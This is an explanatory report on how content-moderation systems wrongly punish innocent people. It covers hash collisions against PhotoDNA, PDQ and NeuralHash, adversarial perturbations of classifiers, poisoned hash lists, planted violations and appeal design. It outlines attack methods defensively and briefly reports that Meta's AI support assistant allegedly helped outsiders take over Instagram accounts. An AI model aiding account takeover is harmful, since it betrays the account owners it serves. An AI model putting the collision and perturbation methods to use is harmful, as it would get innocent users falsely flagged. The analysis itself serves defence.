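Victims' advocates want legal deadlines because platforms have ignored victims who used the ordinary reporting tools. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Michigan researchers and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported 25 under X's own policy on nudity without consent and 25 as copyright violations. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks. Qiwei Li, who led the study, said that legal pressure works and platform goodwill doesn't.

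The experiment took place before the Act's duties began and covered only one platform, but a difference of 25 to 0 is very unlikely to be chance. The experiment also supports the critics, because X granted 25 legal claims from people who didn't exist. The researchers had invented the people in the pictures and posed as them to avoid using real people's images.

Speed matters to victims because the harm continues while an image is online. Pfefferkorn's research found that they fear the image will appear whenever someone searches for their name, which could damage their relationships, education or careers. Li points out that under the Act, victims still have to find, document and report the images themselves, and start again when the images reappear on another site.

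Pfefferkorn nevertheless expects the Act to encourage platforms to "remove first, ask questions never". She is particularly worried about trans people, sex workers who publish their own images, and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Pfefferkorn also expects the government to go easier on platforms close to it, especially X. The EFF unsuccessfully asked Congress to add protections for lawful speech and encrypted services. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes Congress for passing the law with hardly any debate about free speech or due process.

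Both sides could accept a process that keeps the 48-hour limit and adds a check afterwards. The platform would hide the image by the deadline, notify the poster, and restore the image if the poster could show consent. A genuine victim's image would stay offline during the check. The platform would have to withhold the victim's name and contact details from the poster, who may be an abusive former partner. It would also have to read any release carefully, because someone who agreed to pose for a photograph hasn't necessarily agreed to its publication. The platform could delay any strike against the poster's account until the check was over.

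Victims might reasonably fear a penalty for false requests if their abusers could use it to threaten them. Congress could limit the penalty to people who knowingly lie and let only the FTC enforce it. A victim who made an honest mistake would then face no penalty, and an abuser couldn't sue her over the request.

Pfefferkorn expects filing requests on behalf of many people to become a growing business. Platforms could reasonably apply stricter checks to companies that do this than to individuals. A platform could ask each company to register once and prove that its first few clients had authorised it. This would delay very few victims and make it harder for a seller of takedowns to pose as a victims' service.

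## Harmless content built to trigger a detector

The attacks described so far all need somebody to make a false accusation. An attacker can avoid this by altering a harmless file so that a detector marks it as banned. The platform's software then flags whoever posts or stores the file.

### Why unrelated pictures can match

Unlike an exact hash, a perceptual hash tolerates small edits, because it records only a picture's broad structure. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) describes two that platforms use widely. Facebook's PDQ shrinks a picture to 64 by 64 pixels and measures the strength of 256 patterns of light and dark. Each pattern stronger than the median becomes a 1, and the others become 0. Microsoft's PhotoDNA makes a small grey copy, divides it into 36 overlapping squares and adds up the edges in each, which gives four numbers per square and 144 in total.

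To compare two pictures, a platform measures the distance *D* between their hashes. For PDQ this is the number of bits that differ. Pictures A and B match when

*D*(*H*(A), *H*(B)) ≤ Δ

where *H* is the hash function and Δ is a threshold that the platform chooses. In this toy example the hashes have 8 bits and Δ is 2.

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the banned picture | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
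| Banned picture | 10110010 | 0 | Yes |
| The banned picture, saved at lower quality | 10110011 | 1 | Yes |
| Holiday photo | 01100110 | 4 | No |
| The holiday photo, slightly altered | 10100110 | 2 | Yes |

The altered holiday photo matches even though it still shows a beach. A higher Δ would catch more edited copies of the banned picture but also more innocent pictures. Of the 256 possible 8-bit hashes, 37 lie within two bits of the banned one, so about one in seven unrelated pictures would match even without an attacker.

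Longer hashes make accidental matches much rarer, though perhaps not as rare as officials have claimed. The European Commission has put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), trace this figure to a 2019 report by PhotoDNA's creator, which doesn't explain how he reached it. They then searched unaltered photographs of faces for collisions. With NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash, they found several pairs of different pictures with identical hashes after about 65,000 photographs. PhotoDNA produced near-matches after roughly 25,000 to 130,000, depending on the threshold. Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results, and the PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

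These collisions are still rare, since 65,000 photographs form about two billion pairs. But a large platform makes far more comparisons than that. If one pair of portraits in a billion collided, checking a million uploaded portraits against a million listed ones would produce about a thousand false matches. Other kinds of pictures may collide less often, because portraits have similar layouts.

### Making a harmless picture match

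In a targeted collision, the attacker starts with a harmless picture *S* and the hash *t* of a banned one, and looks for a small change δ such that

*D*(*H*(*S* + δ), *t*) ≤ Δ

The attacker doesn't need the banned picture itself and can find δ by trial and error. Software makes many tiny random changes to the harmless picture, measures which ones bring its hash closer to *t*, combines those into one step, and repeats until the hashes match.

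Apple announced NeuralHash in August 2021 as part of a plan to check photos on people's devices for child sexual abuse material before they reached iCloud. NeuralHash made it easier to build harmless pictures that trigger a match, because it is a neural network and an attacker can calculate directly which pixels to change. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the banned list. They tried to alter 10,000 other pictures so that each had exactly the same hash as one of the dog photographs, and succeeded with 90.81%. Most of the altered pictures contained patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

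Struppek and colleagues made the attack somewhat easier by aiming each picture at whichever listed hash was already closest, which an attacker with only one listed hash couldn't do. Apple withdrew its plan after criticism over privacy and security, but NeuralHash is still on its devices, for a purpose that Apple has not disclosed.

PhotoDNA and PDQ don't use neural networks, so Prokos and colleagues attacked them by trial and error, using 30 randomly chosen pairs of pictures. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Atkscopes*, argued that earlier attacks were too slow or too specialised to be a realistic threat. They sped up the search by changing areas of the picture whose size matched the scale at which each hash measures it. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, mathematically described a function that gave the same results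 as PhotoDNA on a large set of test pictures. This let them calculate collisions much faster, including exact ones.

| Study | Hash | Harmless pictures made to match | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | 17 of 30, or 27 of 30 with the best variant | About 4 hours |
| Prokos and colleagues | PDQ | 30 of 30 | About 6 minutes |
| *Atkscopes* | PhotoDNA | 100% | About 30 minutes on an ordinary processor |
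| *Atkscopes* | PDQ | 100% | About 4 minutes |
| Deryck and colleagues | PhotoDNA | 100% or close to it | Seconds or minutes on a laptop |

The PDQ results are less alarming than they look because both teams used a much looser matching threshold than a real platform could. They counted two pictures as a match if their hashes differed in no more than about 90 of the 256 bits, a threshold they chose by comparing 157 test pictures with one another. If the bits of unrelated hashes agreed only as often as coin tosses, about one pair in a million would fall within that distance. Most harmless uploads would then match at least one picture on a blocklist of a million. Prokos and colleagues also reduced the distance to 38 bits and even to zero, but the pictures became visibly noisy.

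The evidence against PhotoDNA is stronger. The pictures altered to trigger it stayed fairly clear even at distances far below the threshold, and an exact collision counts as a match at any threshold. The attack in *Atkscopes* was eight times faster than the earlier one but changed the pictures about twice as much, so some of its speed came from accepting lower image quality.

*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) found all three hashes fairly robust to attempts to hide banned pictures or reconstruct pictures from their hashes. These tests provide little evidence about false matches.

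### What secrecy protects

An attacker needs a way to compute hashes, a hash from the list and, unless the collision is exact, a rough idea of the threshold.

The hashing algorithms are no longer secret. Facebook published PDQ, and researchers extracted NeuralHash from a Mac. Companies had to sign confidentiality agreements to get PhotoDNA, but somebody extracted a working copy from forensic software, and it later appeared on GitHub. Keeping an algorithm secret would make it harder to attack, if the secret lasted. Prokos and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each algorithm and attacked the imitation, but none of the 30 resulting pictures fooled the real algorithm.

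The hash lists are better protected, because organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) share them under strict legal agreements. This also protects the people in the pictures. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) trained software to reconstruct faces from their hashes. The results were imperfect but showed recognisable features such as hair and face shape.

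Secrecy can't stop someone who already has a banned picture from computing its hash. Possessing child abuse imagery is a serious crime, which should deter most people who only want to silence a rival. A list of banned propaganda or memes is more vulnerable, because an attacker may be able to find one of the pictures legally and guess that it is on the list.

There seems to be no documented case of anyone using a hash collision to frame or silence a real person. The researchers ran their experiments on their own computers, using ordinary pictures in place of banned ones. A victim would have trouble recognising such an attack, since outsiders can't look up what is on the list of banned images. But attackers also have easier options, such as false copyright notices, which take a few minutes to write and require no mathematics.

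### Pushing a classifier towards "violation"

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) points out that classifiers don't depend on a list of known files, but share many of the weaknesses of perceptual hashes, including false positives.

The attacker's aim here is to cross the decision boundary, the line between inputs that the model scores as allowed and inputs that it scores as violations. An adversarial perturbation is a small, carefully chosen change that moves an input across this line. If *f*(*x*) is the model's score for a picture *x*, and the platform flags scores above τ, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

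*f*(*x* + δ) > τ, with no pixel changed by more than ε

The limit ε keeps the change hard to notice.

Suppose a simple model multiplies the brightness of each of 100,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results and flags any picture that scores above 50. Someone who knows the weights can raise a harmless picture's score from 10 to 110 by making every pixel with a positive weight one step brighter, on a scale of 0 to 255, and every pixel with a negative weight one step darker. Each change adds 0.001 to the score, and nobody would see the difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.3. This is why a classifier can handle ordinary noise well and still be easy to attack.

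Real classifiers are more complicated, but anyone who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes will raise its score. Shi and colleagues' altered pictures, which made guard models reject innocent requests, exploit the same weakness. An attacker without a copy can submit many slightly different versions of a picture and learn from the results. A platform can make this harder by limiting how many near-identical pictures an account may test and by not revealing exact scores.

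### Wrong entries in the list

A detector can match images perfectly and still punish innocent people if its list of banned images is wrong. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and software automatically removes copies. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how Meta wrongly added a political cartoon about police violence to one of these banks. The software then removed the cartoon from many users' posts. Of these users, 215 appealed and 98% of the appeals succeeded, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. Meta then agreed that the cartoon broke no rule and restored the post in the case, along with other copies.

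Each successful appeal restored one post but left the picture on the list. Meta could have noticed the problem much sooner. If 30% of appeals normally succeed, as in the EU figures, the first five appeals against a listed picture would all succeed by luck only about 1 time in 400 (0.3⁵). Five successes in a row are therefore a good reason to review the entry again, and a false alarm would lead to only one extra review.

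Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of false positives. The Board wanted Meta to limit the time between flagging a doubtful bank entry for review and removing it. CDT (2022), a digital rights group, told the Board that Meta had published little about its banks. It was unclear, for example, whether they included hashes from a database that technology companies share to find terrorist content.

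An attacker can also poison a list by deliberately getting wrong entries added to it. Prokos and colleagues explain how a collision could do this in reverse. The attacker alters an illegal picture so that its hash matches that of a harmless one, such as a campaign poster, and submits it to the organisation that keeps the list. The staff see illegal material and correctly add it. From then on, the platform flags anyone who shares the original, unaltered poster.

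Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, tested a more ambitious version on PDQ and NeuralHash. They chose the poisoned hashes to match photographs that visitors would take at a particular place, such as a room in a gallery. Poisoning 5% of the list gave a surveillance rate of more than 40%. Suppressing one poster might take only one entry, but 5% of a list of a million is 50,000 entries, so this threat comes mainly from governments and insiders, as Hooda and colleagues assumed.

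Some hash lists are hard to check because the organizations that keep them don't have the images. NCMEC runs a service called Take It Down, separate from the Act of the same name, for people with sexual images of themselves from before they turned 18. It computes the hash on the person's own device, so the image never leaves it. The service received 89,000 hashes in 2023, according to Hawkes and colleagues. But NCMEC can't tell from a hash alone whether it came from a sexual image or a newspaper's front page, so the platform has to check when a match appears.

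### Which defences work

Making hashes harder to evade doesn't necessarily reduce false matches. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents DualShield, which protects existing hashes against evasion. DualShield left collision rates unchanged or near zero for most of the hashes tested. One hash, C-PDQ, already had a collision rate of 100% in the configuration tested, and DualShield didn't correct this.

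A second, secret hash is more useful. An attacker who tunes a picture to match a PDQ entry can't deliberately tune it for a hash that runs only on the platform's servers, so the picture probably won't match under the second hash. That hash may leak, as PhotoDNA did, if the platform puts it into software it distributes. *Atkscopes* suggests a related defence, in which the system compares randomly chosen features of a picture.

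Requiring two hashes to agree also lets more banned pictures through. In Prokos and colleagues' tests on lightly cropped pictures, PDQ recognised all of them and PhotoDNA only 71%. A platform that required both to match would have missed at least 29%. Platforms could instead remove a picture automatically when both hashes match and send it to a reviewer when only one does.

Requiring several matches before acting on an account protects well against accidental matches. If each innocent picture has an independent one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident, an account with 10,000 pictures has about a 1% chance of at least one match, but only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of two or more. Apple's plan required a minimum number of matches before anyone could view the pictures, and Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

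That kind of estimate doesn't cover deliberate attacks. If a collision takes a minute to make, raising the minimum from one match to ten means the attacker needs nine more minutes and has to get all ten pictures into the target's account. A high minimum also protects offenders who have only a few banned pictures.

Human review is the best defence when the platform can see its users' content. A reviewer who sees a photograph of a kayak won't confirm it as child abuse, even if its hash matches a listed image. This works against poisoned entries as well as altered pictures. But the reviewer has to judge whether the picture breaks the rule, because reviewers who checked only whether it matched the listed one would have confirmed every removal of the Colombian cartoon. Lawful adult nudity is harder to judge than a kayak, and an attacker who produces thousands of false matches could overwhelm the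 reviewers.

The software also has to wait for the reviewer's decision before acting. Discord's process includes this step, but a bug led to wrongful bans over chessboards and other harmless grids (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*). Review creates a different problem on end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read messages. If a hash wrongly matched a private picture, someone at the company would have to look at it, which is the kind of access encryption is meant to prevent.

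*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human checks against collisions and suggests longer hashes, which need more computing power and storage. Changing to a new hash function can also help if the old one leaks. But whoever keeps the list of hashes may no longer have the original pictures, which may be needed to compute the new hashes.

Lists need their own checks. Apple's proposal required several organisations to vet the entries, so that one careless or compromised organisation couldn't add a picture alone. Before adding an entry, an organisation could also compare the entry's hash with those of many well-known harmless pictures. This would expose an entry aimed at a famous campaign poster, but not one aimed at a private family photograph. Recording who submitted each entry would also let investigators who found one poisoned entry trace everything else from the same source.

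## Planting violations or suspicious activity on a target

An attacker can plant material that breaks the rules by posting in the target's group, hijacking the target's account or playing a pop song while the target is filming. The detector then finds a real violation, but the platform blames the target instead of the attacker. Second hashes and cleaner lists don't prevent this because the detection is accurate.

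### Why a better detector doesn't help

A detector classifies content, but a fair penalty also depends on who was responsible for it. Platforms often assume that people are responsible for whatever appears under their name or in a group they run. This is usually right, and checking every time would be slow, but when it is wrong, the platform makes an attribution error.

Suppose 1,000 accounts contain child abuse imagery, and intruders planted it on 30 of them. If a detector catches 80% of this imagery and the platform bans every account it catches, 24 innocent owners lose their accounts. A detector that catches 99% raises this to about 30. Never flagging harmless pictures wouldn't protect these owners, because the planted pictures are abuse imagery. Better detection therefore raises *p*, the attacker's chance of success in the earlier model.

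Most of the evidence that could clear the target is about accounts and events, and the platform often has more of it than the target does.

| What the attacker plants | What the platform detects | What could clear the target | Who has this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned posts in a rival's group | Violations inside the group | When the poster joined, whether an administrator approved the posts, and whether the same account did this elsewhere | The platform; administrators see only their own group |
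| Banned posts from a hijacked account | Violations under the owner's name | Login records, changed passwords and newly linked accounts | The platform; the owner may lose access with the ban |
| A copyrighted song in someone's recording | A match with a registered song | The recording itself, if it shows where the music came from | The platform and the person who filmed |
| Fake streams of a rival's music | Unnatural listening patterns | Which accounts and playlists produced the streams, and who paid | The streaming service has the first; the seller has the second |

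### Banned posts in a rival's group

In the clearest confirmed case, Facebook removed several groups in May 2019, most of them apparently devoted to memes. According to The Next Web's *Here's why your Facebook groups went secret overnight* (2019), a single user would join a group, flood it with banned images and then report it. Social Media Today reported that Facebook admitted somebody had posted the material "to sabotage legitimate, non-violating Groups" and began restoring the groups. Many other groups protected themselves by becoming secret, which also made it harder for new members to find them.

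TechNadu's *Facebook Groups Go 'Secret' to Avoid Unfair Bans From Troll Reports* says Facebook linked several incidents to the same accounts. Any one group's administrators would have had trouble making that link, since they saw only the intruder in their own group.

Three months after the sabotage, Facebook's *How Do We Help Keep Private Groups Safe?* (2019) explained that violations count against a group if its leaders post or approve them. Otherwise, Facebook would remove the posts individually. The current rule, Meta's *Removing Pages and groups*, dates from November 2024 and is similar. If Meta follows it, a newcomer can't bring down a group merely by posting violations in it. Someone who hijacks an administrator's account still could, and so could an administrator who approves posts without reading them.

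No platform seems to have confirmed a similar attack since. *Discord Child Safety Bans*, by the anonymous blogger R4shSec, alleges that raiders fill Discord servers (communities) with explicit or violent material and then mass-report them, but it doesn't identify a server that Discord removed this way. Discord (2026) says in its child safety rules that it acts against servers "dedicated to" violations, so it shouldn't act against a chess club that was raided. Members of a banned server who posted nothing forbidden themselves may get only a warning or a temporary restriction for a first offence.

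Between March 2025 and March 2026, Discord issued 36,081 warnings to servers with at least 200 members and removed 27,040 servers of that size. It issued 24,367 warnings to smaller servers and removed 209,482. A large community therefore seems much more likely to get a chance to clean up. This doesn't show that Discord treats small communities unfairly, because about 80% of all removals were for scams and other deceptive practices, and scammers can easily open many small servers.

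### Hijacked accounts

Jason Keilman, who fits hearing aids in Michigan, lost his Facebook account in March 2026. ClickOnDetroit's *Hacked, robbed, then banned* (2026) describes a suspicious login from another Michigan city, then one from New York four days later. The intruder took $950 from his business account. Keilman reported the charge, and when Facebook asked him to confirm his identity, he uploaded a photo of himself. About ten seconds later, Facebook closed the account. When he appealed, it told him he was banned for life for child sexual exploitation.

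A vendor told Amelia Smith of STACK Cybersecurity that the intruder had probably shared explicit material so that Meta would ban the account and Keilman couldn't recover it. That is an informed guess based on a common pattern, and Meta gave the broadcaster no explanation. Keilman later got his personal account back, but not his business account.

The Star's *I was hacked. But that was just the beginning* (2026) recounts how an intruder filled a Seattle Times columnist's Facebook account with horrific images on the night of 16 March. Dozens of friends and colleagues called or wrote. Meta suspended the account the next day because of the images. The columnist appealed and recorded a "video selfie", but almost a month later Meta still hadn't decided the appeal.

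A photograph or video selfie shows that the account's owner is the one asking for it back, but it can't show who posted the images, which the platform needs to know before it punishes anyone.

Login records can provide evidence that an intruder planted a violation on someone's account. In *Facebook Disabled Account Christmas 2024 Edition*, Pilz reconstructs his own case from data he downloaded from Facebook. At 3:31 one morning in December 2024, his browser was using its normal login session. At 3:57, an internet address in Cameroon was using the same session, though the intruder may have disguised their real location. The intruder then linked Pilz's account to an Instagram account he had never seen, and at 4:03 Facebook disabled his account because of that Instagram account. The attack took about six minutes, and Facebook's own log contained strong evidence of it.

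Facebook told Pilz to appeal by logging into the Instagram account, which belonged to the intruders. The owner of a Philippine technology site got the same instruction that month, according to TechPinas' *My Facebook Account Was Hacked Despite Having 2-Step Log-in Verification* (2024). The ban locked Pilz out but not the intruders, who bought more than $10,000 of advertisements through Pilz's account in the following two weeks.

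Those intruders wanted to advertise gambling apps, and the ban was probably a side effect, whereas Keilman's intruders may have wanted the ban itself. Neither case shows a rival hiring a hijacker to silence someone. But that attack would leave much the same traces, so a platform that checks for takeovers would protect people against that too.

Recent changes may have made such attacks easier. Schneider (2025) reports in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that since July 2025, Meta's rules have allowed it to disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content. An intruder may therefore be able to get an account disabled without posting anything the owner's friends could notice. In May 2026, according to Krebs on Security (2026), word spread on Telegram that Meta's AI support assistant would help outsiders take over Instagram accounts.

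Nobody outside the platforms knows how many owners lose accounts this way. When the Oversight Board considered a permanent Instagram ban in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), it received more than 750 public comments, some from people who said that strangers had used their accounts before Meta disabled them. These comments show that some people report this problem, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because people who feel wronged are the most likely to comment.

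### Music played to block a recording

Two well-documented cases of police officers using music against people who filmed them date from 2021. In one, activists outside a courthouse in Oakland, California, were recording a sheriff's officer who had asked them to move a banner when he took out his phone and played Taylor Swift's "Blank Space". Engadget's *Cop tried to use a Taylor Swift song* reports that he told them they could record all they wanted, but "I just know it can't be posted to YouTube". When asked whether this was official procedure, he said it was "not specifically outlined", according to Dazed's *Police play Taylor Swift in bid to block BLM protester video*.

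The attempt failed. The activists uploaded the video to YouTube, where it soon had more than 500,000 views, largely because of what the officer had said. Schneier's *Deliberately Playing Copyrighted Music to Avoid Being Live-Streamed* describes a Beverly Hills sergeant who played music at a man who ran a livestreaming account. Livestreams are probably more vulnerable than recordings, because an appeal can restore a recording but can't bring back the audience of a livestream that a platform has cut off.

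Matching software would correctly detect the song in the Oakland video. But the activists hadn't chosen it, and a short burst of background music in a news recording may well be fair use. Anyone who listened could hear this, so the platform wouldn't need private records to clear them. An ordinary Content ID claim brings no strike, so the tactic threatens the video more than the channel.

YouTube does not appear to have announced a rule about music played to block a recording. Muting the song would avoid blocking the whole video, but it could also remove the officer's words. A better remedy would be to leave the video up and, until a person has listened to it, let the music's owner claim at most a share of the advertising income.

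### Fake streams, followers and reviews

Streaming services remove songs when bots seem to be playing them, because fake streams take royalties from other musicians. The Dallas Observer reports that the distributor CD Baby told Paterson, a local musician, that it was removing her album from Spotify over artificial streaming. It gave her no chance to reply. The apparent reason was that someone had put one of her songs on a playlist that bots were streaming. Another Dallas musician, Rosy Lattanavong, lost a song in late 2024 after a sudden rise in streams.

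The distributor TuneCore acknowledges that music can end up on such a playlist without the artist's knowledge. But nothing suggests that a competitor was behind either Dallas case. A promoter may have added the songs to make a fraudulent playlist look normal. There seems to be no well-documented case of someone buying streams, followers or reviews so that a platform would punish a rival, though the method would work the same way for all three. It is also risky, because if nobody notices the fake activity, the attacker has paid to promote the rival.

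According to Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams*, the company sends distributors monthly reports of confirmed fake streams. A distributor may then issue a warning or, in flagrant or repeated cases, remove the music or suspend the account. Artists who believe their streams were authentic can explain to the distributor how they got them. This doesn't help a victim of sabotage, who may agree that the streams were fake and needs to show, without any record of the purchase, that somebody else bought them.

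### Defences and the excuses they create

Real offenders can exploit every defence here by claiming that an outsider posted the material, a hacker did it, or a rival bought it. A platform can limit the problem by removing the material immediately in every case and basing any penalty on its own records rather than the target's word.

**Judging the poster apart from the host.** A group's leaders could post banned material from throwaway accounts and blame strangers. The platform should therefore consider how the leaders respond to the posts as well as who wrote them. If they keep admitting new accounts that post the same kind of material, and never remove it, they share responsibility even if they wrote none of it. Devices or logins shared with the throwaway accounts would be stronger evidence against the leaders. Facebook (2020) introduced a useful intermediate step by requiring members who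 have broken a rule in a group to get approval for their posts there for 30 days.

**Checking for a recent takeover.** Suppose, as before, that intruders are behind 3% of the accounts where banned imagery appears. Suppose also that 60% of hijacked accounts show a new device and changed security settings just before the violation, but only 1% of offenders' own accounts do. These signs have a likelihood ratio of 60 and raise the probability of a hijacking from 3% to about 65%. If the signs are absent, the probability falls to about 1%.

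Offenders could learn to fake the signs of a hijacking by logging in from another phone and changing their own passwords. If 10% of them did, the ratio would drop to 6 and the probability to about 16%. That is too low to clear anyone automatically but high enough to justify a human review before a lifetime ban. The reviewer could look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as the same intruder's device appearing on other victims' accounts. A second "hijacking" on the same account should also count for less than the first.

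Meta already has some of the tools it needs. *Account Integrity* says Meta may ask for more information to establish who owns a compromised account, and the company's newer systems can recognise a takeover from a combination of small changes. The same policy lets Meta disable accounts that are closely linked to violators, which is reasonable for networks of scammers. But a link that somebody created three minutes earlier from an unfamiliar place is better evidence of a hijacking than of common ownership.

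While it checks, the platform can freeze the account, hide the material and end every active session, including access to advertising tools. This works whether the offender is the account's owner or an intruder. The platform should still report child abuse imagery to the authorities and include the login records, which could help investigators find the right person.

**Discounting fake engagement.** If a service simply deletes fake streams and the royalties from them, a saboteur pays for nothing. But dishonest artists would also have less to fear. Suppose $100 buys streams that would earn $300 if nobody noticed, and the service catches them with probability *d*. Without any further penalty, cheating pays whenever

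300(1 − *d*) > 100

so the service has to catch at least two-thirds of the fake streams to deter it. If getting caught also costs the artist $1,000, catching about 15% is enough. That is a real advantage of penalties, and it explains why services are reluctant to give them up. The same penalty, however, would let a saboteur do $1,000 of damage for $100.

A service could penalise only artists whom other evidence links to the purchase, such as payments to the seller or a return to the same promoter after a warning. It could also act against the playlist's creator, as a Spotify Community forum user proposed. IMPALA's *Streaming Manipulation Guidance for Members* (2026) advises independent labels on how to recognise fake streams and playlists. An early report from an artist is some evidence of innocence, but not proof, because a cheat could send one too.

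**Allowing time to clean up.** Facebook (2021) introduced a feature that shows administrators flagged posts before Facebook removes them or gives the member a strike. Administrators can delete a post themselves or ask Facebook to review it. This works for insults and spam, but child abuse imagery can't stay up while volunteers decide. For the worst material, the platform can remove the post immediately and give the administrators a day or two before it considers a penalty for the group.

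Attackers may strike at night, so the allowance should be long enough for an administrator to wake up and respond. Repeat offenders could abuse it by deleting each batch of banned posts just before the deadline. The platform should therefore keep a record of deleted violations and shorten the allowance if the same group keeps needing it. That record also helps honest administrators, who would otherwise destroy the evidence against the intruder by cleaning up.

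## Review, penalties and appeals after a false flag

If a platform freezes an account while someone checks for a takeover, an innocent owner loses access for a few hours, whereas an immediate ban may mean losing the account altogether. This difference matters even when nobody is attacking, because most flags from a very accurate detector can still be wrong when violations are rare.

### Why most flags can be wrong

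On an imaginary platform, users upload 10 million innocent files and 1,000 violations in a day. The detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent files and catches 95% of the violations (its recall).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent files | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,950 flags (8.7%) are correct. If each file came from a different account and the platform banned everyone it flagged, it would ban more than ten innocent people for every offender. The detector is still very useful because it reduces the number of files that need a closer look from ten million to about eleven thousand.

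At a minute per file, 23 people could review all of those flags in an eight-hour day. If they wrongly confirmed 2% of the innocent files and wrongly cleared 5% of the violations, about 900 of the confirmed flags would be correct and 200 would be wrong. That is 82% correct, which may be good enough for removing a post but is poor for a lifetime ban. A second independent review would cut the 200 mistakes to about 4, though in practice it would help less, since reviewers tend to get the same difficult posts wrong.

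The 0.1% is an average over ordinary uploads. An attacker looks for a harmless file that the detector wrongly flags, and it will flag that file nearly every time. If attackers got 500 such files into other people's accounts in one day, the platform's false positive rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.105%. Staff who watched only that figure probably wouldn't notice, even though the detector had flagged all 500 files.

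### How Discord banned about 8,400 accounts by mistake

When an upload matches known harmful material, Discord's software is supposed to pause the user's uploads until a staff member reviews the image. Between May and early July 2026, a bug made the software ban the account instead. Staff reviewed the images and cleared the accounts, but the same bug stopped the software from lifting the bans, according to a company statement that the forum user donn reposted in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*.

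Grid-like images made the Discord case famous but accounted for few of the bans. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, said that about 200 users had lost their accounts over such images in one weekend and about 8,000 over other harmless images since May, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) lists spreadsheets, chessboards and game images among the uploads. Dellinger reports that one user said Discord had permanently suspended him for child abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot.

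| Step | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The software flags images that resemble listed material | It also flagged harmless images, as Discord expects it sometimes will |
| Temporary measure | The user's uploads pause | The bug banned the account |
| Human review | Staff look at the image | Staff cleared the account |
| Release | The restriction ends | The same bug left the ban in place |
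| Monitoring | Someone notices that cleared accounts are still banned | Discord took about two months to notice |

More or better reviewers wouldn't have helped these users, because the reviewers' decisions had no effect. Discord could have found the problem almost immediately by running an automatic daily search for accounts that staff had cleared but the software still restricted. That search should never find any, so even one result deserves attention. Whenever Discord changes the software, it could also send a known harmless match through the whole process on a test account and check that the account works normally at the end.

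Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, so the bug hit about 0.004% of them, too few to show up in most overall statistics. The company reacted after 200 people lost their accounts in a weekend over pictures that were easy to recognise and mock. Discord says it has restored everyone, but Windows Central notes that users on X attached a correction disputing this.

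Nothing suggests that anyone caused the bans deliberately. But while the bug lasted, an attacker could have taken down a target's account by getting them to post one of these images, even if no reviewer made a mistake.

### Choosing a response that fits the evidence

In the example of the 10 million uploads, the detector produces about 10.5 wrong flags for each right one. An automatic response is therefore worthwhile only if it does at least 10.5 times as much good against a real violation as it does harm to an innocent user. Pausing uploads for two hours could easily pass that test when the flag is for child abuse imagery. An immediate permanent ban is unlikely to pass, because the pause would already stop the offender, so banning the account two hours earlier adds very little.

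| Response | Harm if the flag is wrong | Can the platform undo it? | Should a person decide first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced reach | Fewer people see the post, and its author may never learn why | It can restore the reach but not the lost audience | No, if the measure is short and the platform tells the author |
| Upload hold | The user can't post for a few hours | Mostly | No, but a person should review it within hours |
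| Removal | News or a campaign message disappears when it matters | It can restore the post but not the moment | Yes, unless the match is nearly certain or the content can't wait |
| Suspension | The user loses contacts, income and perhaps the evidence needed for an appeal | Partly | Yes |
| Loss of linked accounts | One mistake spreads to a business page or another service | Partly, and each account may need its own appeal | Yes, with evidence about each account |
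| Report to the police | The user may face an investigation and lasting suspicion | Hardly at all | Yes, after looking at the material itself |

Some content spreads too quickly to wait for human review. Anyone who sees a livestreamed attack or a child abuse image can copy it within minutes, and the copies may reach far more people than the original. A hijacked account can send a scam to all of its owner's friends in one evening. In these cases the software should act first and a person should check soon afterwards. But the software only has to stop the spread, which it can do by hiding the material and freezing the account.

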